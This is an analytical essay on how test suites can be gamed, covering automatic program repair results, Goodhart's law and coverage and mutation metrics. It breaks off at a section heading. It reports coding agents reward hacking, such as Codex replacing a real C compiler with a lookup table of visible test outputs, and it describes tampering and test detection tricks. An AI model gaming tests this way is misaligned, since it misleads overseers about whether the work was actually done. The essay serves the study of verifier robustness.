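# When can a test resist the author of the code? Test gaming in software engineering and what it predicts for coding agents

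## What a test proves, and what it means to fake one

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. Much of the world's software is put into use on the evidence of a collection of such tests, called a test suite. Testing works well when the author wants the code to be right and uses the tests to find mistakes, but less well when the author's goal is to pass the tests, because code can pass its tests and still be wrong. The author may be a person, a company, a search algorithm, or an AI coding agent, which is a language model that writes and runs code on its own.

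A leap-year function is small enough to show the whole problem. It takes a year and returns true if that year has a 29 February. In the Gregorian calendar the years divisible by 4 qualify, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. That rule is the *specification*, what the program is supposed to do. Suppose a team checks the function with four tests: 1900 and 2023 should give false, 2000 and 2024 should give true. The four tests are the *verifier*, a word that covers any procedure for accepting or rejecting a program. This lookup table passes all of them:

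```
if year == 1900: return False
if year == 2000: return True
if year == 2023: return False
if year == 2024: return True
```

The program returns nothing for any other year, so it does not meet the specification. Whether a program in fact meets its specification is the *ground truth*. The verifier accepts this program anyway, which is a *false acceptance*.

The specification can also be wrong. Britain used the Julian calendar until 1752, so 1700 was a leap year there, although it isn't one under the Gregorian rule. A function that follows the Gregorian rule perfectly would give a historian of England the wrong answer for that year. Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal methods, points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that even a mathematical proof establishes only that a program conforms to its specification.

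### A longer table

If we add a hundred tests and the author can read them, the table grows to 104 lines and passes every test. It still gives no answer for any year outside the list. Adding more visible tests won't change that, because for any finite list of inputs and expected outputs, the author can write a table that contains only that list.

Programmers who write their tests before their code reply with a maxim that Mark Seemann (2019) quotes in *Devil's Advocate*: "As the tests get more specific, the code gets more generic." This holds for authors who mind typing, who will switch from the table to the one-line rule long before the hundredth year because the rule is less work. Seemann himself plays the opposite kind of author when he reviews a set of tests. He writes deliberately wrong code that passes them, and each success shows him a missing test. One of his wrong versions of a booking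 function accepts every reservation unless exactly seven seats are already taken, and it passes the whole suite. Scott Wlaschin, on the programming site F# for Fun and Profit, calls this kind of author the Enterprise Developer From Hell, a lazy and often malicious colleague who writes code only to pass the test.

Coding agents also write lookup tables of this kind without being asked. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks. Each had visible tests of single features and held-out tests, hidden from the agents, that combined those features. One task was to write a compiler for C, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. OpenAI's agent Codex wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler,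 stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and produced a "compiler" that looked up the answers. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search procedure that chose between the attempts kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. The real compiler was also longer, so a preference for short code would not have favored it either.

Zhao and colleagues then added tests that combined features to the visible suites. The gap between visible and held-out pass rates fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on a database task, grew by 25 points on the compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. They suggest that extra tests help an agent that has the ability to do the task but lacks information, and can backfire when the work is hard. That seems right. As in the leap-year case, a visible test gives useful information to an author who is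 trying to do the job, but it doesn't force an author who only wants to pass to do the job properly.

### What finite testing cannot settle

The classic argument about the limits of testing comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. His *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) considers a machine at his university that multiplied pairs of 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2<sup>54</sup> pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test therefore covers a negligible share of the cases and may miss whole classes of critical ones. Dijkstra concluded that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, he doubted that automatic generators of test cases would help.

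Dijkstra's remark was about a program treated as a black box, which the tester knows only by its inputs and outputs, but people who quote it usually drop that condition. His remedy was to look inside the program. If a reader can see from the code that the leap-year answer depends only on the remainder when the year is divided by 400, then 400 tests, one per remainder, can prove the program correct for every year. If the range of inputs is small enough, the tester doesn't need to read the code at all. When the specification covers only the years 1900 to 2100, 201 tests can prove the program correct, and a 201-line table that passes them is ugly but correct, so it isn't a fake. Wayne counts both situations among the exceptions to Dijkstra's remark.

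Two results from the 1970s show how far the exceptions extend. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection*, proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors, but only if someone first shows that the tests are reliable. Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, called a set of tests reliable for a program if it reveals an error whenever the program is incorrect. He proved that no strategy a computer could carry out produces reliable tests for all programs.

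Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a limit that applies to every automatic procedure, not only to tests. The theorem states that "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". This means that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks, no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether it has that property.

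Suppose a checker could always tell whether a function identifies leap years correctly. Given any program A and an input to it, we could write a new function that runs A on that input, discards the result, and then applies the correct leap-year rule. This function is correct if A stops, but never answers if A runs forever. The checker's verdict would therefore reveal whether A stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for all programs, so no such checker can exist.

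None of this settles whether a particular verifier can be gamed. Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is right about every program in both directions. It leaves room for one that never accepts a wrong program but turns away some correct ones, for instance by demanding a proof along with the code or by admitting only programs written in a restricted form. (A verifier that rejects everything also has no false acceptances, and no use.)

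Dijkstra's argument shows that wrong programs which pass the tests exist among all possible programs, but not that anyone will submit one. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976), a technical report from Virginia Polytechnic, shows what testing can establish when the possible submissions are limited. If the submitted program and a correct one both belong to a known finite set, then finitely many tests are enough to establish whether the two are equivalent. The expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the size of the set, or about twenty for a million candidates. This guarantee no longer holds if an author submits a program from outside the set. Everyday confidence in testing relies on a looser version of the same assumption, that programmers are trying to write correct code.

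### Goodhart's law, and three ways to go wrong

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave *Goodhart's law* its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A pass rate is such a measure. When programmers are trying to do the job, passing correlates with correctness, which makes passing tempting to reward.

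Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation destroys the statistical link between a goal and the proxy that stands in for it. They separate four mechanisms, all of which have counterparts in testing:

- Regressional: whoever keeps the best-scoring of many candidate programs keeps some luck along with the merit. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure.
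- Extremal: a hard enough push on the score leads to programs like the lookup table, which look nothing like the ones on which people first saw passing and correctness go together.
- Causal: a team that edits its failing tests raises the pass rate and leaves the code as it was.
- Adversarial: an author with goals of their own brings about any of these effects, knowing how the verifier will select.

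Goodhart's law describes a tendency and doesn't hold for every measure. Optimizing for a measure does no harm when the measure and the goal coincide, as when 201 tests cover all 201 years a program must handle.

The damage takes different forms, which need separate names because they need different remedies. *Test overfitting* means that a program passes the tests that guided its development but fails other tests of the same specification, whether or not the developer intended this. In SpecBench's database task, agents often wrote a separate piece of code for each kind of query. One such database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the pieces could not work together when a single query needed several of them. Zhao and colleagues found no deliberate trick there.

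*Reward hacking* means passing a verifier in a way that its designers would not count as doing the task. The 2,900-line table is an example, and it also overfits. Zhao and colleagues use the term more broadly, for the entire gap between visible and held-out scores, so for them it also covers the database.

*Tampering* is reward hacking by changing the tests, the scoring code or the environment in which they run. *FrogNano* (2026), on training a small coding agent, counts a submission as a hack if it weakens an existing, unprotected test file. In the leap-year example, this would mean deleting the test for 1900. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen team, 2026) likewise lists changes to tests and expected outputs separately from code that overfits the visible tests. Held-out tests expose the lookup table, but they don't help if the author can rewrite the program that scores them. Write-protecting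 the test files prevents the deletion but doesn't stop the author from using a lookup table.

### Four powers

How badly a verifier can fail depends on which of four powers the author has over it. An author may have any combination of them.

- Learning the result. The author submits a program and finds out whether it passed, or how many tests it passed. Even if the four years are secret, an author who sees the score can try one new line of the table at a time and keep each line that raises it.
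- Reading the tests. This is all that the original table required.
- Changing the tests or their environment. Deleting a test is the crude way. The audit checklist in *TestJack* (2026), a work on auditing coding benchmarks, includes subtler ones, such as redefining equality so that wrong values compare as equal to right ones.
- Recognising that a test is under way. The program behaves well when it detects a test and does something else in ordinary use. *TestJack* tells auditors to look for code that checks for the settings that testing tools leave in the environment, or that reads the test files while it runs.

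Code can sometimes detect a test from its input alone. In another of Wlaschin's examples on F# for Fun and Profit, the malicious developer has to write a sorting function. The checker generates a random list and adds the smallest integer the program can represent to the end. It then checks that sorting this longer list gives the same result as sorting the original list and putting that integer in front. If the last element is the smallest integer, the developer's function moves it to the front. Otherwise, it returns the list unchanged. The function passes 100 random tests without ever sorting anything. Generating the lists randomly did not prevent this, because the developer knew what the test would check and every longer list ended with the same integer.

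### Resistance

With the powers listed, it is possible to say exactly what it would mean for a verifier to hold. Fix a property φ that the program should have, a set of powers, and a budget, meaning a limit on submissions, queries and computing time. Call a verifier V *resistant* at level ε if every author with those powers and that budget gets a wrong program accepted with probability at most ε:

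$$\Pr[\,V \text{ accepts a program from } A \text{ that lacks } \varphi\,] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every such author } A.$$

The property in the definition may be weaker than full correctness, for example "gives the right answer for at least 99% of years", and a verifier can be resistant for that property without being resistant for full correctness. The author's powers matter because a suite that resists an author who cannot see it may fail immediately against one who can. The budget matters because each submission is another chance to pass without having the property. If that chance is an independent 1% per submission, the chance that at least one of a hundred submissions succeeds is 63%. The probability comes from whatever the author cannot predict, such as test inputs that the verifier draws at random after the program is submitted. With four fixed, visible tests, nothing is random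 and the table always passes, so the smallest ε for which the suite is resistant is 1. The definition does not mention intent, so a blind search that happens to find the table also counts as an author.

Most figures for test quality measure the error rate on typical programs, which is the share of ordinary programmers' wrong programs that the verifier accepts. The four leap-year tests are good by that standard. A programmer who forgets the century rule gets 1900 wrong, and one who remembers that rule but forgets the 400-year exception gets 2000 wrong. For the mistakes people usually make, the suite's false acceptance rate could well be close to zero. But an author who reads the tests can always write a wrong program that the suite accepts.

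The error rate is an average over some population of programs, while resistance is a bound on the worst that any permitted author can do. A tester can estimate the average by collecting programs and counting errors, but this can't estimate the bound, because an author may choose the program after studying the verifier. A claim of resistance therefore needs a proof that covers every permitted author or, as weaker support, reports from people who tried hard to break the verifier. A successful attack sets a lower bound on ε, but a failed attack shows only that this attacker, with this budget, did not break the verifier.

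## Automatic bug repair: patches that pass the tests and are wrong

Automatic program repair uses software to try to fix bugs without a programmer. The repair tool starts with a faulty program and a test suite in which at least one test fails because of the bug. It generates changes to the program, called patches, and runs the suite on each patched version until one passes every test. Researchers call this method generate-and-validate. The author of each patch is a search algorithm with no intentions, so any gaming comes from the tests and the search alone. The developers of the early tools published the patches that had passed, so other people could check them.

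### How GenProg searches

GenProg, the best known of these tools, repairs C programs by genetic programming, a search method modelled on evolution. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, by Smith, Barr and colleagues, describes how it works. GenProg runs the tests and records which statements the failing ones execute, to find where to edit. It then generates a population of random patches. A patch can delete a statement, insert a copy of one from elsewhere in the program, or replace a statement with such a copy. GenProg never writes new code, on the assumption that logic a programmer got wrong in one place is probably right somewhere else in the program.

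GenProg scores each patch by a weighted count of the tests that the patched program passes. It uses the scores to select patches for the next round, then combines and alters them. It stops when a patch passes the whole suite or time runs out.

GenProg was meant to have only the first of the four powers listed in the previous section, learning the result of each submission. It can't read an expected output, and it could write the leap-year table only if the pieces were already in the program.

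In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs, including the PHP interpreter and libtiff, a library for image files. Researchers reported similar success on the same collection for two related tools, RSRepair, which searches at random instead of by evolution, and AE, which tries patches in a fixed order.

### What the accepted patches did

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) applied the published patches, ran the patched programs on the inputs in the test suites and compared the outputs with the correct ones. Most of the patches, including 304 of the 414 from GenProg, produced a wrong output for at least one input in the suite that had accepted them. For 37 of the 55 bugs, no GenProg patch produced correct outputs for all the inputs.

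The fault was in the test harness, the code that runs the tests and reports the results. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit code, a number the program returns when it finishes, with 0 meaning it reported no error. The scripts never compared the output image with the correct one, and 137 of the 155 libtiff patches passed the tests with wrong output.

The script that ran PHP's tests was itself written in PHP, and the harness executed it with the patched interpreter, so a patch could change the behaviour of the script that was testing it. The harness also read only the upper eight bits of the script's return status, which are zero after a crash, so a patch that made the interpreter crash counted as a success. In effect this was tampering, though the patches came from a random search. When Qi and colleagues ran the tests properly, only 29 of the PHP patches passed.

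Researchers call a patch *plausible* if it passes every test in the suite, even if it is wrong. After correction for the harness faults, GenProg had 110 plausible patches. Five of them were correct, and those five fixed 2 of the 105 bugs. RSRepair correctly fixed 2 of the 24 bugs it had tried, and AE fixed 3 of 105. (Qi and colleagues judged from the project histories that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes of functionality, so no tool could have fixed all of them.) Qi and colleagues backed each verdict that a plausible GenProg patch was wrong by writing a test that the patch fails.

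Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion or a single inserted statement that exits a function or the program early. According to Qi and colleagues, this usually happens when the only test that uses a feature fails, so removing the feature's code makes the failure go away. One libtiff bug was a faulty check against integer overflow. The suite had a test in which the check fired wrongly but none in which it needed to fire, so the patches removed the check. This reopened an old security hole that let an attacker run code remotely. Other patches left gzip, a compression tool, unable to decompress ordinary files. An earlier experiment had found that programmers could maintain GenProg's patches as accurately as human ones and with less effort. Qi and colleagues remark that this is less surprising given that most of the patches are deletions.

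They then built *Kali*, a tool that can only remove functionality, by deleting a statement or block, forcing a condition to be always true or always false, or inserting an early return. On the same 105 bugs, with a repaired harness, Kali found plausible patches for 27 and correct ones for 3, against 18 and 2 for GenProg. Since a tool that cannot add functionality passed the suites more often than one designed to repair bugs, passing them is very weak evidence of a correct repair. The same suites had worked well enough for human developers, because developers know what a feature is for and don't consider deleting it.

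### Stronger suites, and no patches

Qi and colleagues tried improving the tests. They corrected the harness, added tests that exposed every wrong patch GenProg had produced, and ran GenProg again on the same bugs with the same random seeds. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. They added two more tests to catch those, and on the next run GenProg produced no patches.

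They offer two explanations. The first is that GenProg may not have been able to reach the correct patches. A later tool, SPR, uses a richer set of edits that includes correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could have reached only 3 of these. The second is that the search had nothing to guide it. For most of the bugs, only one test failed at the start, so the faulty program already passed all the others and there was no intermediate score to measure progress toward a fix. Under those conditions evolution turns into random guessing, and RSRepair, which guesses at random by design, reportedly found patches faster than GenProg.

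Both explanations are probably true, and under either one, better tests removed the false acceptances without producing any repairs, because a test suite can only reject patches. Two rounds of extra tests aimed at patches already seen were enough to stop GenProg, but a different search might have found wrong patches that passed the same tests.

### Two suites for the same program

Also in 2015, Smith and colleagues measured how well patches did on tests that the repair tool had never used. Their collection, IntroClass, holds 998 faulty programs that students submitted for six assignments in a first programming course at the University of California, Davis. The assignments included finding the median of three numbers and counting syllables. Each had two independent suites of six to ten tests. The instructor wrote one suite from the assignment text. The tool KLEE generated most of the other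 by analysing a correct solution and choosing inputs that together cover every branch in it.

The main experiment used the 778 programs that passed some of the instructor's tests and failed others. Smith and colleagues gave GenProg either all of the instructor's tests or a random quarter, half or three quarters of them, and ran it 20 times in each setting. GenProg found a patch for about 60% of the programs. Smith and colleagues then ran KLEE's tests, which they had held out, on the patched programs. The median patch passed 75% of them, or roughly six tests out of eight in suites this small, and the mean was 68.7%. RSRepair, which Smith and colleagues call TrpAutoRepair, did about the same. When a program had passed most of its tests before the repair, both tools were more likely to break behaviour checked by the held-out tests than to fix it.

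One of their examples shows how this happens. A student's median function was right for five of the six possible orderings of three different numbers and returned nothing for the sixth, in which the second number is the smallest and the first is the largest. GenProg, working this time from KLEE's six tests, removed one correct condition and inserted this:

```
if (n2 < n1) return n3;
```

The new line, made from the student's own code, is right for the ordering that had failed but wrong for the other two in which the second number is smaller than the first. The function now fails for two orderings instead of one, but it passes all six tests because only one of them, the median of 2, 0 and 1, has a second number smaller than the first.

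Patches that GenProg made with more of the test suite did better on the held-out tests, though the relationship was weak. The source of the tests mattered much more. Patches built on the instructor's tests passed far more of KLEE's tests than patches built on KLEE's tests passed of the instructor's. KLEE's inputs cover every branch of a correct solution, but a faulty program has different branches, and inputs full of zeros and repeated numbers don't expose a wrong comparison. Two possible remedies, trimming patches to their smallest form and taking a majority vote among patches from different runs, left GenProg's held-out scores unchanged.

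The students overfitted too. Their submission system showed them only how many of the instructor's tests they had passed, which is roughly the feedback GenProg gets. Their final programs often failed KLEE's tests, and Smith and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the students and the tools. So people can overfit when their only feedback is a score, even when they are presumably trying to write correct programs.

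Some of the same researchers later moved from small student exercises to real bugs. In *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, Motwani, Soto and colleagues ran four repair tools on 357 bugs from five Java projects. Depending on the tool, between 13.8% and 46.1% of the patches passed every test in an independent suite (a summary elsewhere in the paper gives the upper figure as 41.6%). Larger suites gave slightly better patches. Higher coverage, meaning that the suite executes more of the code, was associated with slightly worse patches, the opposite of the tendency seen in the student programs. Both effects were tiny, so neither study gives much reason to rely on coverage as a protection.

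### How far wrong patches outnumber correct ones

A search that stops at the first plausible patch will usually stop at a wrong one if wrong ones are common enough. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) counted them using the 69 real bugs from GenProg's collection and two newer tools, SPR and Prophet. They ran each tool for 12 hours on every bug it had some chance of fixing and recorded every plausible patch it found. For 45 of the 69 bugs, none of the 16 versions of the search space they tried contained a correct patch, and no bug had more than four.

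For programs other than PHP, Prophet in its standard form found 2,564 patches that passed the tests, of which 7 were correct. For PHP it found 285, of which 18 were correct. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to the size of PHP's test suite, which had 8,471 tests, while the next largest had 773. For three of the PHP bugs, only correct patches passed. For the others, tens of wrong patches passed for each correct one.

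They also gave the tools a larger space of patches to search. When Prophet had a wider choice of conditions to write into the code, its plausible patches for non-PHP bugs rose from 2,564 to 10,968, while the correct ones fell from 7 to 6. The largest search space contained correct patches for 11 of the non-PHP bugs, up from 6. Yet the first patch to pass the suite was correct for only 2 of those bugs, down from 5, and a wrong patch came first for 7 of them. For the PHP bugs, which had a strong test suite, the number whose first plausible patch was correct also fell, from 10 to 4, but mostly because the tool ran out of time before it found any plausible patch.

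Information from outside the test suite helped. Prophet learned from human programmers' patches which candidates were likely to be correct, and tried those first. SPR searched the same space in an order set by hand-written rules. The standard search space contained correct patches for 19 bugs. The first patch to pass the tests was correct for 15 of those bugs with Prophet and 11 with SPR.

### The arithmetic of independent tests

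A short calculation shows what a suite ought to achieve, and where it goes wrong is instructive. Suppose a search considers *w* wrong candidates, each of which passes any given test with probability *q*. Suppose also that the tests are independent, so that passing one makes it no likelier that a candidate passes the next. A candidate then passes all *n* tests with probability *q<sup>n</sup>*, and the expected number of wrong survivors is

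$$w\,q^{n}.$$

With a million wrong candidates and *q* equal to one half, an average of 1,000,000 / 1,048,576, or about one, will pass 20 tests. If the search also contains a single correct patch, that leaves about one wrong patch alongside the correct one. Ten more tests cut the expected number of wrong survivors to about 0.001.

The number of tests needed to leave one survivor is log *w* / log(1/*q*), which grows slowly with the size of the search. At *q* = ½, a search a thousand times larger requires ten more tests. More tests are needed when each one is weaker. A million candidates take 132 tests if *q* is 0.9 and about 1,375 if it is 0.99. By this calculation, a tester should easily keep ahead of any search, because multiplying the number of candidates by a given factor adds only a fixed number of tests.

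PHP's suite has 8,471 tests. If every wrong candidate patch independently had a 0.99 probability of passing each test, almost certainly none would pass them all, even out of a billion billion candidates. Prophet found 267 wrong patches that did, so this model is missing something.

This calculation wrongly gives all candidates the same *q*. If candidate *i* passes a test with probability *q<sub>i</sub>*, the expected number of survivors is the sum of all the *q<sub>i</sub><sup>n</sup>*, and the candidates with the highest *q<sub>i</sub>* make up most of this sum as *n* grows. Suppose 999,000 of the million candidates pass each test half the time, and the other 1,000 pass every test that the suite's author would think of writing. The average *q<sub>i</sub>* is still about one half, but about 1,001 candidates survive 20 tests, and 1,000 survive 8,471 tests. By Jensen's inequality, unequal candidates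 always leave at least as many expected survivors as equal ones with the same average, so *wq<sup>n</sup>* is the best case.

Such tests are correlated across candidates, so a candidate that has passed one is more likely to pass the others. The correlation is strong for repair tools because every candidate is a small edit to a program that already passes nearly all its tests. If only one test reaches the edited code, the others will pass whatever the edit does, and only that one test in a suite of thousands can reject it. In the median example, the patch would still have passed a hundred more tests in which the second number is at least as large as the first.

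The calculation also assumes that the candidate is chosen without reference to the tests. For a lookup table written from the tests, *q* is 1, so *n* doesn't matter. GenProg is in between, since it can't read the tests but breeds new candidates from those that scored well on them. A held-out suite used once gives better protection because it checks one finished program instead of a million candidates. But that program has already passed a related suite, and it may well pass the held-out one for the same bad reason.

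### Checking patches against a specification

*An Empirical Study on the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria* (2025) measured how often this happens on the IntroClass exercises. Zemín, Godio and colleagues had written a formal specification for each exercise, stating what must be true of the output given the input. They used a tool called Pex to analyse each patch's code and look for an input that violates the specification, and counted the patch as correct if Pex found none. Pex can miss violations, so the true number of correct patches may be lower.

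GenProg patched 127 of 570 faulty programs in the study's version of the collection, and 30 of those patches were correct. The study also used 2,120 distinct patches that another team had released from its work on Angelix, a tool that derives patches by solving logical constraints instead of by trial and error. Of these, 422 passed held-out tests, but Pex found a violation in 342 of those (81%). Many studies of repair tools had relied on similar held-out tests, so their estimates of overfitting were probably too low, at least for tools like Angelix.

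Zemín and colleagues also enlarged the visible suites to about 100 and then about 1,000 tests. For most exercises, the added tests covered every input within small bounds, such as all 125 triples of numbers from −2 to 2 for the median exercise. The table gives the number of programs patched, followed by the number patched correctly. The results include Nopol, a tool that repairs conditions in Java programs.

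| Tool | Original suite | About 100 tests added | About 1,000 tests added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nopol | 32, 6 correct | 8, 6 correct | 8, 6 correct |
| Angelix | 89, 23 correct | 36, 33 correct | 20, 16 correct |
| GenProg | 127, 30 correct | 256, 10 correct | 193, 11 correct |

Nopol and Angelix got most of the possible benefit from the first hundred tests. The share of Angelix's patches that were wrong fell from three in four to one in twelve, and it produced ten more correct patches. With a thousand tests, the longer running time made Angelix time out more often, and it lost correct patches as well as wrong ones.

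With the 125 triples in the suite, GenProg patched 67 median programs and none of the patches was correct, while every median patch from Nopol and Angelix was. Zemín and colleagues attribute GenProg's result to the randomness of its search, but that can't fully explain it. The triples include every ordering and every tie, so a function that only compares its three inputs can't pass on all of them and be wrong elsewhere. Something other than the choice of inputs allowed the incorrect patches to pass, perhaps unset variables or another fault in a harness. The first two rows of the table are better evidence of the effect of larger suites.

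### Language models as repairers

Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to write patches. A model can produce new code and was trained on a great deal of correct code, so its patches are far better than random edits. The standard benchmark is SWE-bench, a collection of bug reports and feature requests from real Python projects, each with hidden tests taken from the project's own solution. Because a new bug report rarely includes a test, many repair systems have the model write one from the report and use it to select or improve the patch.

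*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) checked how far such tests can be trusted on 449 of these tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the test the same model had generated, but 50 of them failed the project's tests, an overfitting rate of 21.8%. For the 220 tasks where the patch failed the generated test, a loop then showed the model the test and the error logs and let it revise the code or the test up to 15 times. Another 22 patches passed this way, but 14 of them failed the project's tests, which raised the overall rate to 25.5%. With GPT-4o, the rate rose from 33.0% to 35.9%. Both models are old, and the rates for current ones may be quite different.

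One task came from Django, a framework for building websites, whose administration pages displayed stored JSON data with the wrong quotation marks. The generated test checked one simple value. After refinement, the patch formatted that value correctly but displayed an empty placeholder for anything that can't be written as JSON. The project's hidden test includes such a value and requires it to appear as ordinary text. The error looks like a mistake about a case the generated test didn't cover, rather than a trick to pass it.

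It didn't clearly help to hide the generated test and give the model only a pass or fail signal, which is roughly the feedback GenProg gets. With Claude, the loop then produced 14 passing patches, 8 of them wrong. There were fewer wrong patches than before but also fewer right ones, and the numbers are too small to show whether the share of wrong patches changed. Ahmed and colleagues also tried showing the models the project's own tests for the new behaviour. Between 6% and 11% of the patches that passed still broke something else in the program.

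*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies from GenProg's time to the coding agents, notes that a generated test may share the misreading of the bug report that produced the faulty patch. The errors of the author and the verifier would then be correlated, which is again the problem. Project tests have gaps too. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) cites an analysis in which incorrect patches that passed SWE-bench's tests inflated reported success rates by an average of 6.2 percentage points. Hidden tests also sometimes reject valid patches that do the job differently from the project's developers.

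### What this predicts for a stronger author

An author's strength can go into trying more candidates or into proposing better ones, and the results from repair point in opposite directions for the two. Trying more candidates against a fixed suite made Prophet's first plausible patch wrong more often. Better proposals help a great deal. Suppose a fraction *p* of an author's proposals is correct, all correct proposals pass, and wrong ones pass with probability *f*. The share of accepted patches that are wrong is then

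$$\frac{(1-p)\,f}{p+(1-p)\,f}.$$

Suppose that *f*, the share of wrong patches that pass the suite, is one in five. If an author is right once in a hundred times, 95% of its accepted patches are wrong, which matches GenProg's figure. With the same suite, that share falls to 17% for an author who is right half the time. Much of the improvement since 2012 may have come from better authors in this way, so it is weak evidence about whether the tests got better.

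The gain disappears on tasks that the author can't do. There *p* is close to zero, so almost any accepted patch is wrong, and retries make accepting one more likely. If one wrong patch in five passes the tests, 15 independent attempts will get a wrong patch accepted with probability 96%. Ahmed and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Of the patches that passed the generated test at once, 22% were wrong, compared with 64% of those that passed only after refinement. The tasks in the second group were presumably harder, so the refinement loop itself may not have made the patches worse. Either way, a patch that passes after many attempts deserves less trust than one that passes on the first. Wu and colleagues point out that sampling many patches from a model gives more chances to find a valid fix, but also more chances to find a patch that exploits a weak judge. They caution that the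 ratios measured on the older tools don't carry over.

GenProg's limits also protected its verifiers, but that protection won't last. GenProg could only rearrange existing code, so it couldn't write a table of expected outputs, as Codex did for the C compiler in SpecBench. It got past PHP's test script through a flaw it hit by accident. An author that can read the harness could find the same flaw on purpose and would need only one attempt to exploit it.

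## Coverage and mutation scores: measuring the strength of a test suite

The test suites that accepted GenProg's wrong patches were weak, but researchers discovered this only by examining the patches. Programmers commonly use two measures to estimate a suite's strength before relying on it. *Coverage* is the share of the program that runs during the tests, and the *mutation score* is the share of small, deliberately introduced errors that the tests catch.

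### Coverage

*Statement coverage* is the fraction of the program's statements that the tests execute. *Branch coverage*, also known as decision coverage, is the fraction of the possible outcomes of its decisions that occur during the tests. An `if` has two outcomes, true and false. Here is a correct leap-year function, in which `%` gives the remainder of a division:

```
def is_leap(year):
    leap = (year % 4 == 0)
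    if year % 100 == 0:
        leap = (year % 400 == 0)
    return leap
```

Running it on 1900 executes every statement, so statement coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is only 50%, because the condition is true for 1900 and the tests never make it false. Adding 2023 brings branch coverage to 100% as well. This test does both:

```
def test_is_leap():
    is_leap(1900)
    is_leap(2023)
```

The test covers all the code but never compares the function's answer with the right one, so it fails only if the function crashes. A team could meet a coverage target with tests like this one. It could also switch off a failing test without losing coverage, as long as other tests run the same lines.

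Even tests that check something may run more code than they check. Teamscale's *What does Code Coverage Really Mean?*, a software vendor's analysis, measured how often test suites catch a fault in code they cover. Unit tests, which run small pieces of code, did well. Tests of whole applications varied widely, and the worst suite caught the fault 28.5% of the time.

Larger test suites tend to have higher coverage and catch more faults, so coverage and fault detection can correlate even if coverage itself contributes little. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, separated the effect of coverage from that of suite size. They took the developers' test suites for five Java systems, the largest with 724,000 lines of code, and drew 1,000 random subsets of each size (3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on). For each of the 31,000 subsets, they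 measured coverage and the share of planted errors caught.

When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored suite size, the correlation between statement coverage and errors caught was between 0.81 and 0.95 in every system. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. Among subsets of equal size, the correlation was usually moderate. It was low when they counted only the errors in code that the subset ran, which removes the advantage of running more code. For Joda Time, a library for dates and times, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. Branch coverage was no better a guide than statement coverage, nor was a stricter measure similar to the one US aviation rules require for the most critical software. They conclude that low coverage can point to untested code, but coverage makes a poor target.

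Few of the subsets had very high coverage, so the study could have missed a relationship that appears only near 100%. It also used only tests that developers had written for their own projects, presumably to find bugs, so coverage was a weak guide even when nobody was trying to game it. The study did not count how many developers pad their suites with tests that check nothing. Coverage figures could not reveal this, because a test that checks nothing gets the same coverage as a thorough test that runs the same lines.

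### Mutation scores

A mutation tool makes many copies of a program and introduces one small change into each, such as a different operator, an altered constant or a deleted statement. Each copy is a *mutant*. A suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. These are *equivalent* mutants, and the mutation score leaves them out:

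$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}}$$

The original leap-year suite checks that the function returns false for 1900 and 2023, and true for 2000 and 2024. The table shows the suite's results on four mutants of the function above.

| Change to the function | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete the `if` and the line under it | Killed: 1900 now gives true |
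| Change `year % 100 == 0` to `year % 100 != 0` | Killed: 2024 now gives false |
| Change 400 to 200 | Survives, though 1800 now gives true |
| Change `year % 400 == 0` to `year % 400 <= 0` | Equivalent: a remainder is never negative here |

The suite kills two of the three mutants that count, for a score of 67%. A fifth test, for 1800, raises the score to 100%. The empty test kills none of the mutants, so the mutation score exposes a weakness that coverage misses.

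No program can decide in every case whether a surviving mutant is equivalent, so a person has to inspect the survivors or make an assumption about them. Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that every mutant the developers' full suite missed was equivalent. In one system, these made up 35% of all mutants.

### The competent programmer and the coupling effect

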